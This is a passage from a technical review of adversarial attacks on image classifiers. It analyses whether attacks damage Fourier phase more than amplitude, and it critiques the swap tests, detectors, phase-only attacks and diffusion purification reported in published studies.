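Now suppose that $D$ is equally likely to point in any direction relative to $X$. On average, $a^2$ and $b^2$ are each half of $|D|^2$, so the relative amplitude change and the phase change in radians have the same root mean square:

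$$\frac{|D|}{\sqrt{2}\,A}.$$

The average absolute changes are also equal, at about $0.64\,|D|/A$ each. So equal damage is the baseline for any small perturbation whose direction is unrelated to the image's phases. To show that an attack damages phase more, a researcher has to show a departure from this baseline.

The same geometry applies to MRI, because the scanner records complex numbers with Gaussian noise in the real and imaginary parts. If the noise in each part has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the signal amplitude $A$ is much larger than $\sigma$, the phase error has a spread of $\sigma/A$, according to *Susceptibility artefact correction using dynamic graph cuts*. *Nonlocal Means-Based Denoising for Medical Images* reports that, under the same condition, the measured amplitude varies around $A$ with a spread of $\sigma$, which is also $\sigma/A$ as a fraction of $A$.

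### The exact identity

For larger perturbations, the law of cosines gives an exact relation. The clean and perturbed coefficients are two sides of a triangle with the angle $\Delta\varphi$ between them, and $D$ is the third side:

$$|D|^2 = A^2 + A'^2 - 2AA'\cos\Delta\varphi.$$

Replacing $\cos\Delta\varphi$ with $1 - 2\sin^2(\Delta\varphi/2)$ and collecting terms gives

$$|D|^2 = (A'-A)^2 + 4AA'\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2}\right).$$

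The first term depends only on the amplitudes. The second is zero if the phase stays the same, but it also contains $A'$, so it depends on both phase and amplitude.

If a perturbation of length 10 is at right angles to $X$ and $A = 1000$, the phase turns by 0.57° and the amplitude rises to only 1000.05. If $A = 10$, the same perturbation turns the phase by 45° and raises the amplitude by 41%, to 14.1. In the second case, the amplitude term of the identity is about 17 and the mixed term about 83, out of a total of 100. A perturbation aimed entirely at the phase of a weak wave therefore also changes its amplitude substantially.

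Pointing the same $D$ along $X$ raises an amplitude of 1000 by 1% and doubles an amplitude of 10, without changing the phase. In both directions, the change matters more when the original wave is weaker.

### Why the damage rises with frequency

In natural images, amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$. If a perturbation has the same strength at every frequency, the ratio $|D|/A$ grows roughly in proportion to frequency, and so does the damage to phase and amplitude.

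In a 32 × 32 image that follows the $1/f$ rule exactly and has a pixel standard deviation of 0.25, the waves have an amplitude of about 56 at one cycle across the picture and 3.5 at 16 cycles. If an 8/255 attack spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, $|D|$ is about 1. With random directions, the typical change is about 1.3% in amplitude and 0.7° in phase at one cycle, and about 20% and 12° at 16 cycles.

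Yin and colleagues found that $|D|$ is concentrated at high frequencies for an ordinary network. In that case, the damage should rise with frequency even faster than $1/A$ does. Adversarial training shifts the perturbation's energy towards low frequencies, where the image's waves are stronger and the same perturbation changes them less.

*MANI-Pure* (2025), which describes a purification method, reports that frequency bands with low average amplitude are empirically more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Even non-adversarial noise should distort weak waves more than strong ones. High frequencies usually have low amplitude in images, so greater damage there is poor evidence that an attack targets them, and no evidence about whether it changes phase more than amplitude.

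### Measurements on ImageNet

The most systematic published measurements of both components come from Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*. They took 512 random ImageNet images and attacked them with PGD and AutoAttack, under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets of several sizes. Their targets were four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG19, DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt) and a vision transformer. At each frequency, they calculated the average relative change in amplitude and the average change in phase:

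$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{A'-A}{A}\right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left|\varphi' - \varphi\right|.$$

Both rose roughly steadily with frequency, as expected from the geometry. Since the pattern held for very different networks and attacks, it probably depends more on the spectrum of photographs than on any one classifier.

The results are two sets of curves, one showing amplitude change in per cent and the other showing phase change as an angle. One curve may look higher or steeper only because its scale is different. Converting the angles to radians makes the two comparable for small changes, so an average phase change of 5.7°, or about 0.1 radians, corresponds to an average amplitude change of 10%.

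Even this conversion fails at high frequencies. A phase can turn by at most 180°, while a relative amplitude change has no upper limit. Suppose two waves have amplitudes of 100 and 1, and for each of them $|D|$ is 10 and $D$ has a random direction. On average, the strong wave's amplitude changes by about 6% and its phase turns by about 4°, while the weak wave's amplitude changes by about 900% and its phase turns by about 86°. The averages for the pair are roughly 450% for amplitude and 45°, or 0.79 radians, for phase. A few very weak waves can therefore dominate the amplitude average while affecting the phase average much less.

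Another problem with the phase formula is that it subtracts two angles between 0° and 360°. A turn from 359° to 1° is only 2°, but the subtraction gives 358°. If the calculation used the printed formula without correcting for this, it would have overstated the phase damage. For small turns, the average would be nearly twice its true value, because the rare crossings of 0° each add almost a full circle.

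Pei and colleagues infer more from the difference between the curves than these measures support. They say that low-frequency amplitude is almost unaffected while phase is damaged at all frequencies, and for that reason their purification method treats the two differently. A perturbation with random directions would change both by equal small amounts at low frequencies. The real difference could be larger, but showing that would require putting both curves in the same units and wrapping the angles correctly.

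### Gaussian noise as a baseline

Pei and colleagues also prove two theorems about Gaussian noise. Their interest is in diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. Such a model's forward process mixes an image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step $t$ increases. They scale the Fourier transform so that each noise coefficient has an average squared amplitude of 1. In the corrected version in their appendix, the first theorem gives the variance of the amplitude change as

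$$\mathrm{Var}(A_t - A) \approx \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{2} - \frac{(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2}{16\,A^2\,\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The second gives the variance of the phase change in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the wave's remaining amplitude with that of the noise at the same frequency:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta\varphi) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 1/\mathrm{SNR}^2}} - 1, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,A}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;|\varepsilon(u,v)|}.$$

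They conclude that the forward process damages amplitude and phase at every frequency, and damages both more as $t$ increases.

The formulas look unrelated, but they agree when the wave is much stronger than the noise. The second term of the amplitude formula then becomes negligible. Dividing what remains by the squared amplitude of the surviving wave, $\bar\alpha_t A^2$, gives a relative variance of

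$$\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{2\,\bar\alpha_t A^2}.$$

The phase formula reduces to $1/(2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2)$, which is the same quantity when $|\varepsilon(u,v)|^2$ equals its average value of 1. Gaussian noise therefore damages phase and amplitude equally, as in the baseline.

The theorems are less useful for weak waves. The phase formula replaces an arctangent with its argument, so the variance it gives goes to infinity when the noise is as strong as the wave. The exact variance there is only 0.82, a typical phase shift of 52°. The amplitude formula assumes a high SNR and eventually gives an impossible negative variance. So these formulas imply the steady increase with $t$ only while a wave remains clearly stronger than the noise.

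### Attacks that show in the amplitude spectrum

Older work on detecting attacks gives evidence that amplitude changes too. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) attacked VGG-16, a convolutional network, with five methods and trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell the attacked CIFAR-10 images from the originals. One version of the detector used only the amplitudes of the input image and another only its phases. Three of the attacks, FGSM, PGD and BIM (FGSM repeated in small steps), had a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. The other two, DeepFool and C&W, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

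The table gives the amplitude detector's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks attacked images above clean ones, and the phase detector's detection rate. Guessing would give 50% on either measure.

| Attack | Amplitude detector | Phase detector |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7 | 52.3 |
| BIM | 97.8 | 52.8 |
| PGD | 97.9 | 51.6 |
| DeepFool | 60.9 | 50.7 |
| C&W | 56.1 | 50.5 |

These numbers alone do not show that attacks change amplitude and hardly touch phase, which would be the opposite of what Li and colleagues claim. A detector is given one image without its clean original, so it can only detect departures from what is normal. Amplitudes normally fall with frequency, and a perturbation adds energy at frequencies where the picture has little. If $D$ is as long as $X$ and points in a random direction, for instance, the average amplitude rises by 27%.

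The phase at any one frequency has no comparable pattern. It can take almost any value across photographs, and this is still true after a random shift. A linear classifier that uses each angle separately would therefore miss even large phase changes, so the phase detector's failure is not evidence that the phases stayed the same. The amplitude detector's success does show that these attacks change the amplitudes in a regular way.

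Phase became more useful inside the network. Harder and colleagues also took the Fourier transform of VGG-16's feature maps, the grids of numbers that its layers compute from the image. For BIM, detection from phase rose from 60.6% in the earliest layers to 99.7% in later ones. For DeepFool and C&W, combining the phases of several layers worked better than combining their amplitudes on CIFAR-10, but worse on CIFAR-100. Like Yıldırım's feature swaps, these results concern the phase of feature maps rather than of the photograph.

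Their attempt to locate the trace by frequency is harder to interpret. Using only part of the input's amplitude spectrum, they detected BIM well from the bands numbered 8–16 and 16–24 (98.0% and 98.5%) and poorly from 0–8 and 24–32 (53.8% and 59.0%). They concluded that attacks mainly affect the middle frequencies. But the highest frequency along the side of a 32-pixel image is 16 cycles, so numbers up to 32 probably refer to positions in the DFT, where one half of the spectrum mirrors the other. The mirrored bands have similar scores, which fits this reading. If zero frequency comes first, as it usually does in the output of a Fourier routine, the two middle bands contain the highest frequencies.

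DeepFool and C&W are hard to detect mostly because they change an image so little. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (2021) compared ten ImageNet pictures with their attacked versions and found that DeepFool and C&W left the pictures more similar to the originals than FGSM or PGD did.

The size of the perturbation matters in the same way for AutoAttack. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) dropped the phase features and trained detectors on amplitudes alone. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the detector that used only the input images detected every attacked CIFAR-10 image and 99.3% of the attacked ImageNet images. The abstract calls these figures "detection accuracy", but they don't count false alarms. The F1 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms, was 98.2% for CIFAR-10 and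 87.1% for ImageNet. If half of the test images were clean, the ImageNet detector must have flagged about 29% of the clean ones as attacked.

At 2/255, the F1 scores fell to 85.0% and 60.2%, although AutoAttack still fooled the undefended networks on 93.1% of the CIFAR-10 images and all the ImageNet ones. An attack can therefore succeed while leaving only a faint trace in the amplitudes. The attackers in these experiments were unaware of the detector, and Harder and colleagues leave adaptive attacks as an open question. The results show that attacks such as PGD change amplitude, but not whether they change phase more.

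### How much of the perturbation a swap keeps

The geometry also shows what a component swap does to the size of a perturbation. The squared distances of the adversarial-phase and adversarial-amplitude images from the clean coefficient are, respectively,

$$4A^2\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (A'-A)^2.$$

Dividing each by $|D|^2$ gives the share of the perturbation's energy that each swap keeps. The table averages these shares over all directions of $D$ and gives the root-mean-square changes in amplitude and phase. All its figures are calculated from the formulas above, not measured from real attacks.

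| Length of $D$ relative to $A$ | Amplitude change | Phase change | Energy kept by phase swap | Energy kept by amplitude swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 4° | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 21° | 53% | 49% |
| 1 | 67% | 52° | 73% | 45% |
| 2 | 132% | 86° | 37% | 44% |
| 3 | 220% | 93° | 18% | 54% |

For small perturbations, each swap keeps half of the energy. When $D$ is as long as $X$, the phase swap keeps much more than the amplitude swap. Once $D$ is more than about 1.8 times as long as $X$, the amplitude swap keeps more, because amplitude can keep growing after the phase change has reached its limit. The same kind of random noise could therefore seem to act mainly through phase or mainly through amplitude, depending on how strong the image's frequency components are.

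The shares need not add up to 100%, because the phase swap uses the old amplitude $A$ where the identity has the product $AA'$. When $D$ is as long as $X$, the largest phase changes occur in waves that the perturbation has shrunk. Restoring their old amplitude increases the effect of the phase change, and the shares add up to 118%. When $D$ is three times as long as $X$, most waves have grown, so restoring their old amplitude removes energy and the shares add up to only 72%.

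This matters for the swap tests by Tan and colleagues, in which PGD's adversarial-phase images fooled ResNet-18 about twice as often as its adversarial-amplitude images. In the idealised 32 × 32 image, $|D|/A$ is at most about 0.4, even in the corners of the spectrum. With random directions, each swap would keep close to half of the energy. Real coefficients vary around the average, and some are much weaker, but for an image like this the variation should make the two shares differ by only a few percentage points.

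Random geometry probably doesn't explain the large gap under PGD. Either more than half of PGD's energy lies at right angles to the image's coefficients, in which case the attack really does change phase more than amplitude, or the network is more sensitive to the part of the perturbation at right angles. Smooth images are a possible exception, since most of their high-frequency coefficients may be smaller than the perturbation's.

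### Ratios and energies

Another experiment illustrates how much the choice of units matters. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) reduced either every amplitude or every phase angle of clean images by the same ratio, in steps of 10%. ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a vision transformer, were both more sensitive to the reduction in phase. ViT-B was still 85.6% accurate when every amplitude was reduced by 90%. The researchers attribute the greater success of attacks on phase to this difference in sensitivity.

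However, changing phase and amplitude by the same ratio does not change the image by the same amount. If the phases are spread evenly between −180° and 180°, shrinking them all by 10% produces a change with 3.3% of the image's energy, compared with 1% for shrinking the amplitudes by 10%. Shrinking by 50% instead gives 73% and 25%.

Multiplying every amplitude by 0.1 reduces the picture's brightness and contrast to a tenth but leaves every edge in place and the relative strengths of the waves unchanged, while shrinking the phases moves the waves out of alignment. ViT-B's result therefore shows that it tolerates dark, low-contrast pictures, not that it can do without the amplitude spectrum.

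The same researchers also swapped components between different images, so they did not have to choose a ratio. ResNet-50 gave 2.0% of the fused images the label of the phase source and 0.1% the label of the amplitude source. For ViT-B, the figures were 33.9% and 0.3%. Nearly all the remaining images got a third label. Neither network usually followed the amplitude, though the example of the revolver with a jigsaw puzzle's amplitude might suggest otherwise.

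An image that combines one picture's phase with another's amplitude can be much closer, in pixel terms, to the picture that supplied the phase. Suppose the two pictures have the same average spectrum, unrelated phases, and amplitudes that vary independently around that average, as those of random noise do. The combined image then has a correlation of about 0.79 with the picture that supplied its phase and about zero with the picture that supplied its amplitude.

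### What a fair test would need

A fair swap test would compare two images whose differences from the clean image have equal energy. After computing the usual swaps, a researcher could achieve this by multiplying all the phase turns by one factor and all the amplitude changes by another. Any remaining difference in error rate would then reflect the direction of the change and not its size.

The test would also need a random-noise control. The most informative one would keep the attack's $|D|$ at every frequency but randomize the direction of each $D$, adjusting mirrored pairs so that the pixel values stay real. Such noise will rarely change a label at 8/255, so the test should compare the change in loss as well as the error rate. If phase changes from random noise also raised the loss more than amplitude changes of equal energy, the network would be more sensitive to phase in general. If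 only the attack showed this difference, the explanation would have to involve the particular directions in the attack's perturbation.

No published swap test appears to use either control. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues adjust for how much of the perturbation each swap keeps.

A simpler test of whether an attack changes phase more than amplitude is to calculate, for each frequency, how much of $|D|^2$ lies at right angles to $X$. A share above 50% would mean that the attack favours phase over amplitude. The calculation needs only the clean images and their adversarial versions. Repeating it for an ordinary and an adversarially trained network would also show whether the direction of the attack could explain their different swap results.

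## What attacks on phase alone or amplitude alone achieve

Swap tests separate the phase and amplitude of a finished attack, but letting the attacker change only one of them compares the two more directly. A phase-only attack changes the phases and keeps every amplitude, and an amplitude-only attack does the reverse. If a network is more sensitive to phase, the phase-only attack should fool it with a smaller change to the image.

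Restricting an attack to phase alone or amplitude alone removes about half of the attacker's freedom. A greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 pixel values, and its spectrum has 514 independent amplitudes and 510 independent phases. (Four of the coefficients are always real, so their phase can only be 0° or 180°.) An attack that changes pixels directly can produce any image that a phase-only attack can, so with the same limit on pixel changes and a perfect search it could never do worse. Some experiments have found phase-only attacks stronger, which suggests that the pixel attacks' search was imperfect.

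### How the loss depends on phase and amplitude

An attacker who wants to turn the phases needs the gradient of the loss with respect to each phase. As before, let $G$ be the DFT of the pixel gradient, and let $\gamma$ be the angle from $X$ to $G$ at one frequency. Since a small amplitude change moves the coefficient along $X$ and a small phase change $\Delta\varphi$ moves it a distance $A\,\Delta\varphi$ at right angles, the formula for the change in loss gives

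$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{|G|\cos\gamma}{N^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{A\,|G|\sin\gamma}{N^2}.$$

These are the contributions of one coefficient. In a real image its mirrored partner has to change too, which doubles them.

*PhaseAT* uses a phase gradient of the same form, $-2\,\mathrm{Im}(G_X \odot X)$, where $G_X$ is the gradient with respect to the complex coefficients and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. This formula comes from Wirtinger calculus, a set of rules for differentiating with respect to complex variables. *Through a Steerable Lens* (2025) shows that a gradient step under these rules is an ordinary gradient step on the real and imaginary parts.

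The two linear classifiers from earlier show both cases. For the slow wave in the strip (4, 3, 2, 1), $A$ and $|G|$ are both 2.83. With weights (1, 1, −1, −1), $\gamma$ is 0°, so the score changes by 1.41 per unit of amplitude, and a small phase change does not affect it. With weights (1, −1, −1, 1), $\gamma$ is 90°, so the score changes by 4 per radian of phase, and amplitude does not affect it. If the strip had ten times the contrast, the change per radian of phase would rise to 40, while the change per unit of amplitude would stay at 1.41.

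The factor $A$ also affects maps of sensitivity. Nie and colleagues found that the gradient of CLIP's loss with respect to amplitude was largest at middle and high frequencies. The phase gradient at each frequency includes the factor $A$, which is largest at low frequencies, so a map of the phase gradient could look quite different for the same network.

### Making the budgets equal

There is no natural way to convert a phase change in radians into an equivalent change in amplitude. The simplest limit on a phase-only attack caps every phase change at the same angle, as *PhaseAT* does, but this allows much larger changes to the image at some frequencies than at others. In the idealised 32 × 32 image, a phase change of 0.1 radians changes the coefficient by about 5.6 at one cycle across the image and by only 0.35 at 16 cycles.

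Phase shifts of the same size at every frequency can also be more damaging than they look. *PhaseAT* scales each step by a mask computed from the phase gradient, which probably keeps the shifts small at most frequencies. On tissue images from hospitals that the network had not trained on, average accuracy was 85.7% with the mask, 56.5% without it, and 77.9% with ordinary training.

One could use matching relative limits, such as 10% for amplitude and 0.1 radians for phase, but these would still let strong waves move much further than weak ones. Another option is to limit how far each coefficient may move in the complex plane. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) describes an attack with this kind of limit, though it doesn't separate phase from amplitude. High-frequency versions of the attack succeeded with smaller perturbations than low-frequency ones.

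Applied to each component separately, a limit of this kind would make a clean comparison. If every coefficient may move by a small distance $\epsilon$, the largest increase in loss is approximately

$$\frac{\epsilon}{N^2}\sum |G|\,|\sin\gamma| \;\;\text{(phase only)}, \qquad \frac{\epsilon}{N^2}\sum |G|\,|\cos\gamma| \;\;\text{(amplitude only)}.$$

The factor $A$ no longer appears. If the direction of $G$ is unrelated to the phases of the image, the two sums are equal on average, so a consistent gap between them would mean that the network is more sensitive to one component than to the other. The largest published comparison instead limits the total pixel change.

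### Convolutional networks and transformers

Gihyun Kim, Juyeop Kim and Jong-Seok Lee made that comparison in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. Their framework can change amplitude, phase and pixels together or separately:

$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(A\,\delta_{\text{mag}}\;e^{i(\varphi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\right) + \delta_{\text{pixel}}.$$

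The attack replaces negative amplitudes with zero and keeps the final pixel values between 0 and 1. It changes amplitudes by multiplication because they vary so widely that the researchers couldn't get an additive version to work well.

There is no fixed budget. The attack minimises $\lambda\,\ell_2(x', x) - L$, where $\ell_2$ measures the difference between the two images and $L$ is the classification loss. A larger $\lambda$ gives a fainter perturbation, and the researchers tried eight values from 1 to a million. They then compared attacks at the same peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image quality in decibels:

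$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared pixel change}}.$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a PSNR of 30 dB, and a typical change of about 0.8/255 gives 50 dB. Two attacks with the same PSNR change the image by the same energy, so comparing attacks at equal PSNR avoids the unequal perturbations that complicate swap tests. Three other measures of image quality gave similar trends.

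The main comparison covered two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ResNet152, and four transformers: ViT-B, ViT-L, Swin-B and DeiT-S. With enough distortion, every attack fooled every network nearly all the time. At equal PSNR, the results depended on the network:

- The pixel attack was the strongest against both ResNets.
- The phase attack was the strongest against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B.
- DeiT-S was most vulnerable to the pixel attack, like the ResNets. It had learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, and a version trained without this was more vulnerable to the phase attack.
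- The phase attack was usually stronger than the amplitude attack.

When success rates were high, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel attacks but more vulnerable to both phase and amplitude attacks. Above about 45 to 50 dB, where all the attacks were weaker, this disadvantage disappeared for the ViTs and DeiT-S. The transformers' training set was also larger, but the trends were similar among networks pre-trained on the same data.

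The researchers also found that the phase attack distorted images mostly at high frequencies when it targeted ResNet50 and at low frequencies when it targeted the transformers. Restricting the phase attack to high frequencies made it stronger against ResNet50. Against ViT-B, this restricted version was the weakest and the unrestricted phase attack was the strongest. They concluded that transformers rely more on phase and low frequencies than convolutional networks do.

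### Problems with the phase conclusion

Two of these results must partly reflect how well the attacks searched for perturbations. A pixel attack could have made every image that the phase attack made, and an unrestricted phase attack could have changed only high frequencies. In both cases the more restricted attack did better at the same PSNR, so the less restricted attack must have missed better perturbations. In the supplementary results, attacking phase and amplitude together was also no better than attacking one of them, and was worse against transformers. Kim and colleagues suggest that having more variables makes the search harder.

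The step size may be part of the reason. All the attacks used the Adam optimiser, which starts with steps of about the same size for every variable, with the same setting of 0.005. The pixel attack therefore starts by changing each pixel by about 0.005, or about 46 dB. The phase attack starts by shifting each phase by about 0.005 radians, which comes to about 58 dB in an image with a pixel standard deviation of 0.25. These first steps are much finer than the pixel attack's, and they change strong, low-frequency waves more than weak ones. This could give the phase attack an advantage against a network that is vulnerable at low frequencies, even if the network has no special sensitivity to phase. The amplitude attack also changes strong waves more, because it multiplies amplitudes, and transformers were more vulnerable to that attack as well.

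Kim and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on linearity. They moved each image in a straight line from its clean version to its attacked version and tracked the features that ViT-B and Swin-B computed. The features changed direction sharply on the way to the pixel-attacked images but moved steadily towards the phase-attacked ones. They argue that transformers are non-linear enough to resist a linear change to the pixels, while a phase change is itself non-linear and avoids this protection. The result shows that the phase attack had found a better direction, but both paths were straight lines between pixel images, so it is hard to see how the non-linearity of phase could have mattered.

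Their evidence from attention is weaker still. Attention maps show which parts of an image a transformer gives most weight to. For DeiT-S, the maps before and after an attack had an average correlation of 0.873 for amplitude attacks, 0.886 for phase attacks and 0.918 for pixel attacks. They write that the phase attack changed attention most, but the correlation was lowest for the amplitude attack. The pixel attack changed attention least, although DeiT-S was most vulnerable to it.

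The frequency result is better supported, because the same phase attack produced distortion in different frequency bands for ResNet50 and the transformers. It also agrees with later filtering experiments by Chen and colleagues. However, it may not extend to all transformers, because it disagrees with the results of Nie and colleagues for CLIP, which often uses a transformer to process images. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) still describes vision transformers as relying strongly on low-frequency phase, without separating the well-supported part of this claim from the doubtful part.

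### Later tests and purification

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, reused this attack framework to test purification. Their purifier adds enough Gaussian noise to an image to partly cover any perturbation, and a diffusion model then removes the noise. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, with and without purification. The figures for attacked images are averages over three sets of 512.

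| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B | ResNet-50, purified | ViT-B, purified | Swin-B, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 76.0 | 78.8 |
| Pixel | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 64.3 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Amplitude | 13.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 67.1 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| Phase | 12.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Phase and amplitude | 9.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 77.4 |
| All three | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 64.3 | 74.7 | 77.3 |

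Without purification, phase and amplitude attacks were almost equally effective. On ResNet-50 their effects differed by 0.2 points, far less than the variation between the three sets of images. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because Amerehi and Healy used a single value of $\lambda$ and did not match the attacks for PSNR, so the amplitude attack may have distorted the images more. Both spectral attacks reduced ViT-B's accuracy more than ResNet-50's, as in the earlier study.

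Purification restored ResNet-50's accuracy to within about six points of its level on purified clean images, and the transformers' accuracy to within two points. The paper reports an improvement of up to 7.73 × 10⁵ per cent for Swin-B, but this figure is so large only because accuracy started near zero. The kind of attack made little difference. This is roughly as expected, since purification begins by adding Gaussian noise, which damages phase and amplitude equally when the wave is much stronger than the noise.

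The attack's loss includes only the classifier, so the attacker apparently did not account for the purifier. An attack designed to survive the purifier's noise and denoising would be a harder test, and might reveal a difference between phase and amplitude that this one did not.

Amerehi and Healy also tested networks trained against pixel perturbations of up to 4/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 63.9% accurate on clean images, 49.6% under the phase attack, 48.1% under the amplitude attack and 29.5% under the pixel attack. For an adversarially trained ViT-B, the figures in the same order were 67.8%, 66.0%, 65.4% and 63.3%. Training against pixel changes also gave considerable protection against attacks on phase or amplitude alone, again with hardly any difference between the two.

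Phase looks more important in multimodal language models, which give text answers to questions about images. In *Forbid Your Attention*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran swap tests on four of these models with three kinds of attack. The adversarial-phase images were almost as effective as the complete adversarial examples, while the adversarial-amplitude images were much less effective. When they combined the phase of one picture with the amplitude of an unrelated one, the models' answers followed the first picture 86% to 89% of the time.

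The remaining 11% to 14% of answers followed the amplitude, so none were counted as a third label. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, ViT-B gave a third label to about two thirds of such images, so the scoring may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues then designed a "phase-aware" attack, which changes pixels near the edges that stand out in the phase-only picture. Those changes can also alter amplitude. Wani and colleagues similarly attribute failures of vision-language models to "phase drift", although their band-limited attacks could change both components.

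### Networks whose inputs have their own phase

Some instruments, including MRI scanners, produce images with a complex number at every pixel. In a radar image, the number's magnitude gives the strength of the echo, and its angle gives the returning wave's position in its cycle. Some networks for such data also use complex numbers in their internal calculations.

This phase belongs to the input values, so changing it at one pixel changes only that pixel. The pixel values of a photograph are real numbers with no angle to change. A photograph's phase appears only after the Fourier transform, and changing the phase of one wave changes pixels throughout the image.

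Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Perturbing the Phase*, attacked networks for radar images and prostate scans. They let each complex value $x$ move by less than $\epsilon$ in the complex plane, under all three attacks they compared. The unrestricted attack could use the whole disc around $x$, the magnitude attack only the line through $x$ and the origin, and the phase attack only the arc on which the size stays the same. The arc allows a turn of up to

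$$2\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2|x|}\right),$$

or any turn at all if $|x|$ is no more than $\epsilon/2$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a value of size 0.1 can turn by 5.7°, a value of size 0.01 by 60°, and a value of 0.005 or less freely. This solves the problem of units, because the limit is a distance in both cases.

They tested real-valued and complex-valued versions of ResNet and ConvNeXt on both datasets. Magnitude attacks were generally the weakest. Single-step phase attacks were weaker than unrestricted ones, as theory requires when the search for a perturbation works well, but multi-step phase attacks were stronger. On the radar data, with $\epsilon$ at 0.01 or higher, multi-step phase attacks reduced every network's score to zero, and the unrestricted attacks never did.

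Eilers and colleagues find it surprising that phase attacks outperform unrestricted attacks, which could make the same perturbations. They suggest that the restriction makes a good perturbation easier to find. If so, part of the advantage of phase attacks comes from the search, as it probably does in the transformer experiments. The comparison with magnitude attacks is better evidence of sensitivity to phase, because both attacks are restricted and have the same limit. But it concerns the phase of measured values, and a network could be very sensitive to the angle of a radar echo without being particularly sensitive to the Fourier phase of a photograph.

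However, the same geometry would work on the Fourier coefficients of photographs. Each coefficient could move only within a disc of radius $\epsilon$, along an arc in a phase attack and along a radial line in an amplitude attack. Both attacks would then have the same limit at every frequency, which matching PSNR does not ensure.

### What can be exploited and what is exploited

Even a fair test of this kind would measure only how well an attack works when it can change nothing but phase. An ordinary pixel attack can change both phase and amplitude, so it may succeed in another way.

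Suppose a classifier with the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) labels a strip "steep" if its score is above 3 and "shallow" otherwise. The strip (4, 3, 2, 1) scores 4. A phase-only attack can change the label by shifting the phase of the slow wave by 42°, which lowers the score to 2.97 but changes some samples by 0.93. FGSM lowers the score to 2.96 by changing each sample by only 0.26, which reduces the slow wave's amplitude and leaves every phase unchanged. The success of the phase-only attack therefore doesn't show that FGSM works by changing phase.

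The ResNet results raise the same possibility for real networks. At equal PSNR, the pixel attack was stronger than the phase-only attack. Unless the search worked better for the pixel attack, that attack must have used amplitude changes that the phase-only attack couldn't make. Swap tests give more direct evidence of what pixel attacks exploit, because they start from the perturbation that a pixel attack finds.

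## Whether relying on phase makes a classifier robust

If attacks succeed by damaging phase more than amplitude, a classifier that relies on phase should be easier to fool, so the damage alone does not justify building defences on phase. Li and colleagues respond by arguing that some phase patterns survive an attack and that a classifier can learn to use them.

A rise in robust accuracy is not enough to confirm that relying on phase makes a classifier robust. Changing the amplitudes of training images might help because, like cropping, it gives the network more varied images to learn from. The attack used in the test might also have missed perturbations that would have fooled the network.

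These explanations predict different results. If the gain in robustness comes from using phase, changing amplitudes during training should help more than other changes to the images. If the gain comes from variety in the training images, unrelated changes should help about as much. If the attack was incomplete, the gain should shrink under AutoAttack or an adaptive attack.

### Training on swapped images

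Tan and colleagues trained networks on clean images and one kind of altered copy: complete adversarial examples, adversarial-amplitude images or adversarial-phase images. They recomputed the copies as the network changed during training. Adversarial-amplitude images always have clean phase but unreliable amplitude, so training on them should teach the network to use phase. Training on adversarial-phase images should teach it to use amplitude.

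They also trained networks with APR, which replaces a training image's amplitude with that of another image or an edited copy of the same image. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255. APR trains without an attack, so its figures are the same in both halves of the table.

| Attack used in training | Network | APR | Complete adversarial examples | Adversarial-amplitude images | Adversarial-phase images |
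|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ResNet-18 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 30.6 | 33.5 |
| FGSM | WideResNet | 0.3 | 45.7 | 28.7 | 38.4 |
| FGSM | DenseNet | 0.0 | 31.6 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| PGD | ResNet-18 | 0.3 | 53.9 | 47.9 | 44.0 |
| PGD | WideResNet | 0.3 | 46.2 | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| PGD | DenseNet | 0.0 | 37.3 | 28.9 | 30.2 |

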